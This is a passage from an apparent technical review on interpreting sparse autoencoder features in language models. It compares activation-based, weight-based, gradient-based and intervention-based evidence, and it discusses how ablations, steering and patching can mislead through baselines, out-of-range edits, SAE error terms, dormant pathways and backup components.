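The models had different kinds of SAE, so the differences may come from the SAEs rather than the models. A change in a later feature can be part of the intended effect. For example, if a feature for positive sentiment activates a later feature for praise, this may be how the model expresses the sentiment. Overlap between features was not the main warning sign in every model.

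### The same feature in different contexts

Average scores can also hide variation from one text to the next. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for the name Mike with a feature described as being about aquariums and fish. The model was solving a problem about a man who writes letters, and it called him "Aquaman" but still gave the correct answer. The aquarium feature would presumably have a different effect in a sentence with no place for a name.

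Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how a feature's effect varies between texts in Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). For each text on which a feature is active, they ran the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction, with and without the feature, and subtracted one set of logits from the other. Both runs lack the error term, so the difference comes only from the feature, but it is the feature's effect in a model without that term.

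Ablating a feature always changes the activation along the same line, since it subtracts a multiple of the decoder direction. Later attention and MLP blocks can turn this into different changes in the logits, depending on the rest of the text. To measure how consistent these changes are, the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between them over all pairs of texts. The average is 1 if the feature always changes the logits in the same direction. When the average was low, they tested for other patterns, such as effects that lie within a few dimensions.

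The features studied came from three kinds of SAE and fell into two groups. A trained mask had selected the "value-like" features for changing a city's country in the RAVEL test. The "pointer-like" features were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task that requires the model to use information from the prompt, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. The table shows the number of features with each pattern of effects, excluding value-like features with fewer than eight usable texts.

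| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| One line, with effects in both directions | 0 | 14 |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 12 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 2,589 |
| No pattern met the criteria | 159 | 5,960 |
| **Total** | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1% of the pointer-like features and 0.2% of the value-like features had one consistent direction. The pointer-like features were still important. For example, ablating nine of them together in a TopK SAE reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features that were about equally active left it at 93.6% on average.

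A feature can have the same function in every context and still have inconsistent effects on the logits. Suppose that a feature helps the model copy a word from the prompt, and that ablating it lowers only that word's logit. Ablation then changes only the "apple" logit when the word is "apple" and only the "car" logit when it is "car", so the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0. A researcher could reasonably claim that this feature supports copying, but adding a fixed direction to the logits would not reproduce its effect.

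The result for value-like features is harder to interpret. In the ReLU SAE, the mask selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and probably not all of them represent countries. Some of the inconsistency could therefore come from features that had no single meaning. The 5,960 features in the last row met none of the criteria, but the criteria depend on thresholds the researchers chose, so meeting none of them doesn't prove that a feature has diffuse effects. Hoang and colleagues examined only one layer of one model and at most 64 texts for each feature.

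Comparing a feature's effects on logits is also a stricter test of consistency than comparing its effects on concepts. A feature for positive sentiment might make "delicious" more likely in a restaurant review and "gripping" in a film review. Its effects on the logits would have little in common, but it would make both reviews more positive. Mueller and colleagues' probes would measure the same effect in both cases, but averaging the results could hide sentences on which the effect reverses. To claim that a feature has a consistent effect on one concept, a researcher would have to score that concept, and several others, separately on each text.

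## Choosing features by activation or by effect

A feature that ranks first by activity may have little effect on the model's output when it is edited. Researchers who want to steer a model towards a concept usually look for a feature that is active when the concept is present, then change that feature and expect the concept to change in the output. To find it, they might rank features by how well their activity correlates with a label, or read descriptions based on the texts on which each feature is most active. These methods use only ordinary runs of the model, but an edit can put the model in a state that those runs never included.

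### What observed activations leave open

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that activations and outputs alone generally don't determine the effect of editing an activation. Let F(x) be the model's output for an activation x, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose a researcher has run two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3, and wants to know how adding one unit of a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) would change the output. The table gives three functions that fit both runs, where a and b are the coordinates of x.

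| F(x) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (3, 0) | Effect of adding (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | +0.6 |
| a + 5b | 1 | 3 | +4.6 |
| a − 5b | 1 | 3 | −3.4 |

The dot product of the activation and the feature's direction is 0.6 on one prompt and 1.8 on the other, so it correlates perfectly with the output in all three cases. But adding the feature could raise the output a little, raise it a lot, or lower it.

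The general argument works the same way. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, which is the horizontal axis in the example. Let v be any vector perpendicular to V, and x₀ one of the observed activations. Then the function

G(x) = F(x) + v · (x − x₀)

equals F on every observed activation, because v · (x − x₀) is zero there. But the effect of adding Δ to the activation differs between the two functions by v · Δ. If Δ lies even partly outside V, some choice of v gives the effect any value at all, positive or negative. Correlations, differences between group averages and probe weights are the same under F and G, so none of them can reveal the effect.

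This limits only what researchers can infer from observations, since anyone with access to a real model's weights can compute the gradient of its particular F. The proof also restricts inference most when there are few prompts. Guo and colleagues analyse prompts in groups of at most eleven, with the same task, answer and length within each group. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands, so over 99.9% of a typical steering edit, by length, lay outside V. With enough varied prompts, the differences might span the whole space, and the proof would no longer apply.

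### Three ways a probe can mispredict an edit

Even with many prompts, a probe can give a poor prediction. Here the probe is a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score, which is the dot product of its direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. Multiplying the line's slope by the average change in the score gives a predicted effect. Guo and colleagues compare this with the attribution, the first-order estimate used in attribution patching. For an edit Δ, the attribution is the average of Δ · ∇F(x) over the prompts, where ∇F is the gradient. They show that

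probe's prediction − attribution = s + c − e

Each term on the right has a different cause:

- The Stein residual, s, comes from using the slope between prompts in place of the slope at each prompt.
- The omitted-variable term, c, arises when the feature's score varies together with something else that affects the output and that the edit leaves alone.
- The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but ablation removes more from some activations than from others.

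Their examples isolate one term at a time. The last column of the table adds the exact average effect of each edit.

| Term | Output and observed activations | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x³, seen at −1 and 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | b, where a and b are always equal | Add 1 to a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x²/4, seen at 0 and 2 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

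In a language model, the omitted variable could be another feature. For example, one feature might be active on plural subjects without affecting the verb, while a second feature, active on the same sentences, determines the verb. A researcher who probed only the first feature would attribute the second one's effect to it.

In the last row, the probe predicts the change exactly, while the attribution is twice the actual change. Setting x to zero leaves one output at 0 and lowers the other from 1 to 0, an average change of −0.5. The attribution overestimates this because the curve is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 0 and 2. The equation therefore doesn't show that attribution better predicts the effect of a full-sized edit, and researchers have to test that on real models.

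### Gradients and probes in four models

Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one residual stream SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by their importance for predicting the output and accounts for correlations between them. They used 7,063 prompts to select the features and 1,755 others to test them.

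In Gemma-2-9B, FDFI selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. The table gives the probability of the correct answer on three prompts after ablating one of two features.

| Prompt | Answer | No edit | Feature ranked 1st ablated | Feature ranked 23rd ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In Turkey, people commonly speak" | Turkish | 0.349 | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| "Most people in Lebanon speak" | Arabic | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.462 |
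| "Italy's most widely spoken language is" | Italian | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.629 |

Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changes the probability of "Turkish", even though this edit is four times as large as the other one on that prompt. Gradients predicted both results well, with predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations of the log-probability and actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. The example is only an illustration, because the researchers chose it after seeing their overall results and their selection rule required a task in which features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by FDFI.

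The overall results are better evidence. The researchers ablated each selected feature by itself and compared the change in the answer's log-probability with both predictions. Errors are again in standard deviations.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
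| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's signs seem less accurate than chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there. When they gave probes the average over all positions instead, these zero predictions almost disappeared. The new probes still overstated the effects, and their sign disagreed with the attribution for 16 to 54% of features, depending on the model and the type of average. The gradient also has the advantage of using the model's own computation on the same prompt, so it is closer to a low-compute version of the experiment than to a forecast.

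The advantage of gradients depends on the size of the edit. For very small steering edits, attribution had the right sign for all 380 features in one test, while the probe's slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. Attribution's success here is almost guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the effect per unit of a tiny edit. When the researchers added a feature's direction at its maximum strength, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the features FDFI had selected. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65 to 74% of them. Mueller and colleagues steered at five times the maximum, and Templeton and colleagues clamped some features at up to ten times the maximum, so gradients would be a poor guide to experiments like these.

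Attribution also ranks features less reliably as edits get larger. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit when the edit was one standard deviation of the feature's score. This was true of 16 combinations at the maximum strength and 5 at five times the maximum, where choosing at random would give about 3. Adding up the attributions of several features can also mispredict the effect of ablating them together. On the Italian prompt, the summed predictions for one set of ten features implied that ablating them would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

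Attribution can still help to choose features for later use. The researchers chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablated them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23, but the results varied too much between tasks to establish whether attribution or FDFI is better.

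A larger effect isn't necessarily more specific, as Mueller and colleagues found when they chose features in a similar way. These tests measured only the log-probability of the answer. Researchers could look for more specific effects by computing attributions for several concepts and keeping features with a large value for only one.

### Features that detect and features that promote

Researchers can also check directly whether a feature promotes the tokens associated with it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, begin by multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores. This method, called the logit lens, gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then compute two scores:

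input score = share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are on its list

output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − r/N) p

Here N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list. The researchers measure r and p on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while applying a strong steering edit. If steering makes a listed token the most likely continuation, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

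Two features in Gemma-2-2B or 9B show the difference between activation and effect. One in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering it weakly did nothing, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with text about a girl whose "hair" was a mess.

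Among 6,800 randomly chosen features in the two models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in between had low scores on both. A feature with a low output score may still have an effect, because that effect might depend on later layers and involve tokens that are not on the feature's list.

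Steering worked better with features that had high output scores. The researchers counted how many listed tokens appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The count averaged about 0.5 or 0.6 for all features and between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. This comparison is partly circular because the same list determines both the output score and the measure of success. The steering benchmark AxBench provides a more independent test. A language model rates how well the text incorporates the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, and the benchmark combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 2. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B.

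| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a supervised fine-tuning method | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench had published, but their scores rose by factors of only 1.9 and 1.2 over their own results without selection. The selected features may also cover an easier set of concepts, because the selection removes features that steer badly. Their steering method passes on the edited reconstruction without the error term, so the scores include any damage from omitting it.

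Later work also suggests that activity is a weak basis for selecting features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics was consistently suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so a ranking can miss useful features that split off from the same concept. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) started with features that were active more often on a task than on neutral prompts, then discarded those that hardly changed the output. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining features still needed more than the largest steering strength tested. In a later layer, 46% did, so a feature in a late layer is not necessarily easy to steer with.

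### Whether interpretability predicts usefulness

If features' activity usually matched their effect, SAEs with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, using 90 SAEs that covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe features and predict which texts would activate them. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring method, using 100 features from each SAE.

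Kendall's coefficient between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of SAEs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token. At 520 active features it was −0.22, although the interval for that group includes zero. These results compare averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are better for steering.

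Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They report that this improved steering scores by about 53% on average compared with selecting by output score. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer predicted how well a feature steered. The selection itself might partly explain this, because features chosen for strong effects differ less in how well they steer. But the result gives researchers no reason to use interpretability to choose among features already known to have strong effects.

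AxBench's ratings penalise broken or irrelevant text, but they don't measure steering's effects on other specific concepts. A feature with a high steering score may therefore still be unsuitable for a claim about one concept.

### What the weights show

The logit lens needs only the SAE's and the model's weights. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) apply this idea to both a feature's encoder and its decoder. Multiplying the feature's encoder weights by the model's input-token vectors shows which tokens tend to activate it. The decoder direction shows which tokens the feature promotes. They also compute how this direction would affect the next attention block, by changing what a position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to it.

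The researchers call a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in Gemma-2-2B and 9B met these criteria, with thresholds they set by inspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features met them in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. When the researchers looked instead at which tokens activate a feature, the pattern reversed. This fits the division that Arad and colleagues found between early features that detect tokens and late features that promote them.

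To check the decoder results, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the text where it was most active. They measured how much each ablation changed the score of the token most strongly associated with that feature in the weights. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and matched in size. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

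The weights can therefore predict a real effect without any text. But the test used texts and tokens where the effect should be easiest to see, and it compared only the size of the change, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on typical text or whether other concepts change as well. Most features in the Gemma models failed the criteria, so this method gives no clear list of promoted tokens for them.

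### Matched features that are never active

A feature's decoder direction can match a concept's direction exactly even if the feature is never active on that concept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested this in a toy model that stores 22 concepts in 8 dimensions. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 features and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction. He then presented each concept by itself 500 times and called the matched feature inert if it was never active.

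In the first test, 2 of 22 matched features were inert in a good SAE, and 17 of 22 (77%) were inert in a deliberately poor one. Most of those 17 fell below the usual threshold for a match, a similarity of 0.9, although the abstract describes the 77% as a share of the features that met it. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible procedure and counted only features that met the threshold, 2 of 22 were inert in the good SAE and 3 of 18 in the poor one.

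Both inert matches in the good SAE had a similarity above 0.999 because Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, as he notes is common. The toy model stored some concepts in pairs with opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. A feature with direction (1, 0) is active on the first concept, but the encoder's ReLU sets it to zero on the second. It still counted as a perfect match for both. Ablating it on the second concept does nothing, although subtracting its direction steers the model towards that concept.

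A researcher who kept the sign would have rejected both of these matches, so they are partly an artefact of the matching method. The experiment also comes from one author and used a very small model. His check on GPT-2 found a good match for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those seven features was inert, which is too small a sample to estimate how common the problem is. The study still shows that a feature can match a concept's direction almost perfectly without being active on the concept. As with absorption, researchers can check for this by running the encoder on texts that contain the concept.

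### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | On which texts a feature is active, and what its activity predicts | What happens when a researcher changes the feature |
| Weights | Which tokens the feature's direction favours, and what the next attention block can read from it | How strongly the feature is active on real text, and most effects that pass through later layers |
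| Gradients | The approximate effect of a small edit on a chosen output, for given prompts | The effect of a large edit, or of changing several features together |
| Interventions | The effect of one edit, at one strength, on the outputs that the researcher measures | The effect on other outputs, and what the feature contributes when nobody edits it |

Interventions are the slowest to run, so researchers usually have to shortlist features with a faster method first. A shortlist based only on activity can leave out the best candidates. The feature that made the model write about hair had an input score of 0, so a researcher who looked for the features most active on the word "hair" would not have found it.

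## When an intervention gives a misleading answer

A researcher can measure the effect of an edit correctly and still misread it. An edit might overstate a feature's role because it creates an activation that the model never produces on real text, or understate that role because later layers compensate for the feature's removal. These errors have different causes, so no single check catches all of them.

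### The value that replaces a feature

Papers use "ablation" for edits that differ in their replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. SAE features are a partial exception, because most features are at zero on most texts. Zero can still be unusual within a task. For example, if every prompt names a city, a general city feature might never be zero.

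*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the average value over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses the value from another, randomly chosen text. (Some papers also say "resample" when the other text is a matched counterpart.) Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

These choices can give very different results. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2, 4 or 6 on three equally common kinds of text, and later layers turn a strength f into a score of max(0, f − 3). The score is then 0, 1 or 3. The table shows how each ablation changes the score on two of these kinds of text.

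| Replacement | New strength | Change where the strength was 6 | Change where the strength was 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| Resample, on average | 2, 4 or 6 | −1.67 | +1.33 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of turning the feature off. Mean ablation compares the effect of the feature's strength on this text with the effect of its average strength. On the second text, where the feature is weaker than average, mean ablation strengthens it and raises the score. Resampling measures how much the output depends on having this text's strength rather than another text's. It gives a different result from mean ablation here because the average score (1.33) is not the score at the average strength (1). The mean can also be a value that never occurs, for example if a feature is at 0 on half of the texts and 6 on the other half.

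The choice of replacement value can also change the size of a circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) needed more components to maintain performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation. It suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. Researchers should therefore report which value they used and repeat the main result with another, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does with mean ablation.

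### Edits outside the model's normal range

Steering experiments often use strengths that a feature never reaches on real text, and the result can depend heavily on the strength chosen. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), steering with a feature for the health effects of coffee worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8. A researcher who tested only one of these factors could have reached a different conclusion about the feature depending on which one they chose.

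*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains such failures by assuming that real activations occupy a small region of the activation space, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further an edit moves them from that region. This is an assumption, not a finding, but it fits results for Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), where stronger uniform steering moved activations further from their original values and made the text less coherent.

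An intervention of normal strength can still produce an unusual activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose the real activations for some class fill a disc of radius 5 around (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the disc, 7.1 from the centre, even though each coordinate's value occurs in real activations. The same can happen when a researcher patches one feature and leaves related features alone. In experiments, Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between two group averages), DAS and SAE reconstructions all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

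Such a departure does no harm if later layers are unaffected by the direction the activation moved in. Whether it matters also depends on the claim, since the result may be good evidence of what a direction can do but not of what it normally does, as with the clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Very small edits and gradients can mislead in the opposite way. On a plateau, where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, they can suggest that a feature hardly matters even if a larger change within its normal range would alter the output. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated real-text activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Randomly drawn activations had no such plateau. *Characterizing stable regions*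 (2024) reports that regions of stable output are much larger than the regions in which the network is exactly linear.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus seen with real activations, even when the features' statistical and geometric properties were matched. A plausible set of feature strengths is therefore not enough to make later layers treat an assembled activation as they would a real one.

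Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 was especially sensitive to movement towards another real activation, which might mean that it responds to the directions of real concepts. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this comparison was flawed because moving from one activation towards another also removes part of the first, which has a large effect of its own. When they instead added the difference between two other activations, real activations had little more effect than random ones with the same average and covariance. They think this may be related to the earlier observation that ablating a feature changes the output much more than doubling it does, although both edits move the activation the same distance.

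The choice of baseline also matters for SAE features. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the directions of features that were inactive in the text. This changed the output more than moving them in uniformly random directions did. Compared with the more realistic random differences, however, features from some SAEs had larger effects and features from others had smaller ones. A larger effect than uniform noise is therefore little evidence that the model uses a feature. A better control is a random edit of the same length that follows the natural variation of the activations.

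Researchers can also run the same edit at several strengths. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested 40 features at 15 strengths and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This limit excludes edits that break the model, but a fluent answer can still come from an unusual activation. To support a claim about what a feature normally does, the effect should also appear at strengths that the feature reaches on comparable texts.

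### What the error term contains

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction deletes the error term, which can change the model's predictions more than the error's size suggests. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that a reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than a random point at the same distance from the original activation. This raised the concern that SAEs make small errors in the directions that most affect a model's predictions.

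Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the result but found that the random noise used for comparison again had unrealistically small effects. Suppose that a later layer uses the component along one direction in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small. An error of length 1 along that direction changes the component by 1, while a random step of length 1 typically changes it by only about 1/√768, or 0.036. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and so do SAE errors. When Lee and Heimersheim used random steps with a realistic covariance, the effects were generally close to those of the errors. They were nearly equal at layer 6, but the comparison varied considerably between layers. At least in some layers, SAE errors are not unusually destructive for realistic changes of their size, but they still change the output, so a researcher cannot treat them as harmless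 noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the errors contain. They used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a linear map from each activation x to its error ε:

ε ≈ Bx

A linear map fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others explained 15 to 72% of the variance of the error vectors, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the errors must contain a good deal of structured information about the activation.

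Some of this information probably belongs to concepts that the SAE has not learned, like the missing first concept in the triangle example. The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as SAEs gained features, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at fixed sparsity. SAEs trained separately on the two parts left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the nonlinear part were also slightly harder to interpret.

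More features alone may not remove all of the error. A stronger encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Both parts increased the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so later layers do not simply ignore the nonlinear part.

A researcher can keep the error term to avoid the distortion that deleting it would cause, but the term can still contain part of the concept they are trying to remove. Suppose a text's sentiment contributes 5 units to an activation, and a feature captures 3 of them while the error term contains the other 2. Ablating the feature leaves those 2 units in place, so the result understates sentiment's effect. Patching has a similar problem. If a researcher replaces the feature values from a text about Paris with those from a text about Tokyo but keeps the error term from the Paris text, any information about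 Paris in that term remains.

To check whether the error term contributes to the result, a researcher can patch it alone, which gives its indirect effect, and then patch it together with the feature. If the error has a large effect, the experiment has not isolated everything the activation contains about the concept. This result does not show which concept produced the effect, because the error mixes several kinds of information.

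### Edits that open a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. The direction can combine two parts:

- A disconnected part varies with the concept, but later layers do not read it.
- A dormant part can change the output, but has about the same value on both texts.

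For example, suppose that two texts have the activations (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and that later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the texts but has no effect. The second could have an effect but is always zero. Now a researcher patches the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the first text into the second. The dot products with this direction are 1.41 and −1.41, so the patch adds 2.83 units of it:

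(−2, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 2)

The later layers' reading rises from 0 to 2. Patching either the disconnected part or the dormant part alone would have no effect. Yet if a positive reading produces the first text's answer, the patch appears to have found where the model stores the concept.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a GPT-2 task where the model must identify which person receives an object. A direction in the hidden units of one MLP block seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little to the task. They found the same problem in factual recall. MLP hidden units are especially susceptible because they usually outnumber the block's output coordinates, so changes along many directions have no effect on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone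 to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because the definition can also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions reported in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The disagreement arises partly because the same activations can be described in more than one way. In the example, we could replace the two coordinates with readings along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both readings vary with the concept, and their effects on the output cancel out on ordinary text. The patch changes one without the other. We could say that the model has two real representations of the concept that cancel, or that the patch has created an effect from nothing. Makelov and colleagues consider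 it implausible that so many MLP blocks would contain perfectly cancelling representations. On either interpretation, the patch does not show how the model produces its normal answer.

Finding the true route is difficult in a real model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to test whether a successful edit depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS usually found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed individual hidden units outside their normal range, or added new units, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. In subject–verb agreement, the share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

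Measuring how far edited activations were from natural ones did not reveal the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at separating edits whose success depended on a planted pathway from edits that succeeded genuinely, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading edits were often closer to natural activations than the genuine edits were. Checking that an edit stays close to natural activations therefore does not show that it uses the normal mechanism.

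Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. They restricted each later hidden unit to its usual range for the answer the model had given, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed units outside their range or added new ones. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

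In unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. For mean-difference patching, which resembles steering, the figure was at most 0.2%. These low rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because in the models with planted pathways the same check found 80 to 94% of the misleading successes that involved out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations. The check also covers only MLP units at the last token position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

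The experiments did not include SAE features, which should be less prone to this problem than DAS directions. DAS learns a direction from its effect on the output, so training can favour a direction with a dormant part. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, and a dormant part makes the reconstruction less accurate. In the two-dimensional example, the direction (1, 0) reconstructs (2, 0) perfectly, while the best reconstruction with (0.71, 0.71) is (1, 1), which has a squared error of 2.

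A small dormant part produces much less reconstruction error, with a squared error of only 0.04 for a direction of (0.995, 0.1). But if a researcher steers with 20 units of this direction, ten times the strength needed for the reconstruction, the dormant reading rises by 2, as it did in the patching example. Strong steering can therefore turn a small flaw in a decoder direction into a large effect. The risk may also rise when researchers search many features for the largest effect, or train an SAE on the model's output.

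A researcher can check a feature in MLP hidden units by removing the part of its direction that the block's output weights map to zero, then patching along the rest. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), and the patch has no effect because the second coordinate is the same on both texts. If the direction carried the concept through the block, the patch would still have an effect. This exact test does not work for the residual stream because later layers can use a direction in many ways. The researcher has to examine how the effect travels through those layers instead.

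### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can have a small effect because other parts of the model take over. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, which found that some later components in large language models were normally inactive but became active as backups after an earlier component was ablated. A researcher who measured only the final output could therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier component was unimportant.

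Suppose a feature normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup component adds 2 only when the feature is ablated. Ablating the feature then lowers the score by 1. This is the correct total effect of the ablation, but it understates the feature's normal contribution.

A researcher can separate the two by holding the backup component at its original value during the ablation. The score then falls by 3. But fixing one component while another changes can create a combination the model never produces. Liu and Chen give a related warning that their own check can overstate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if the restriction makes later layers compensate.

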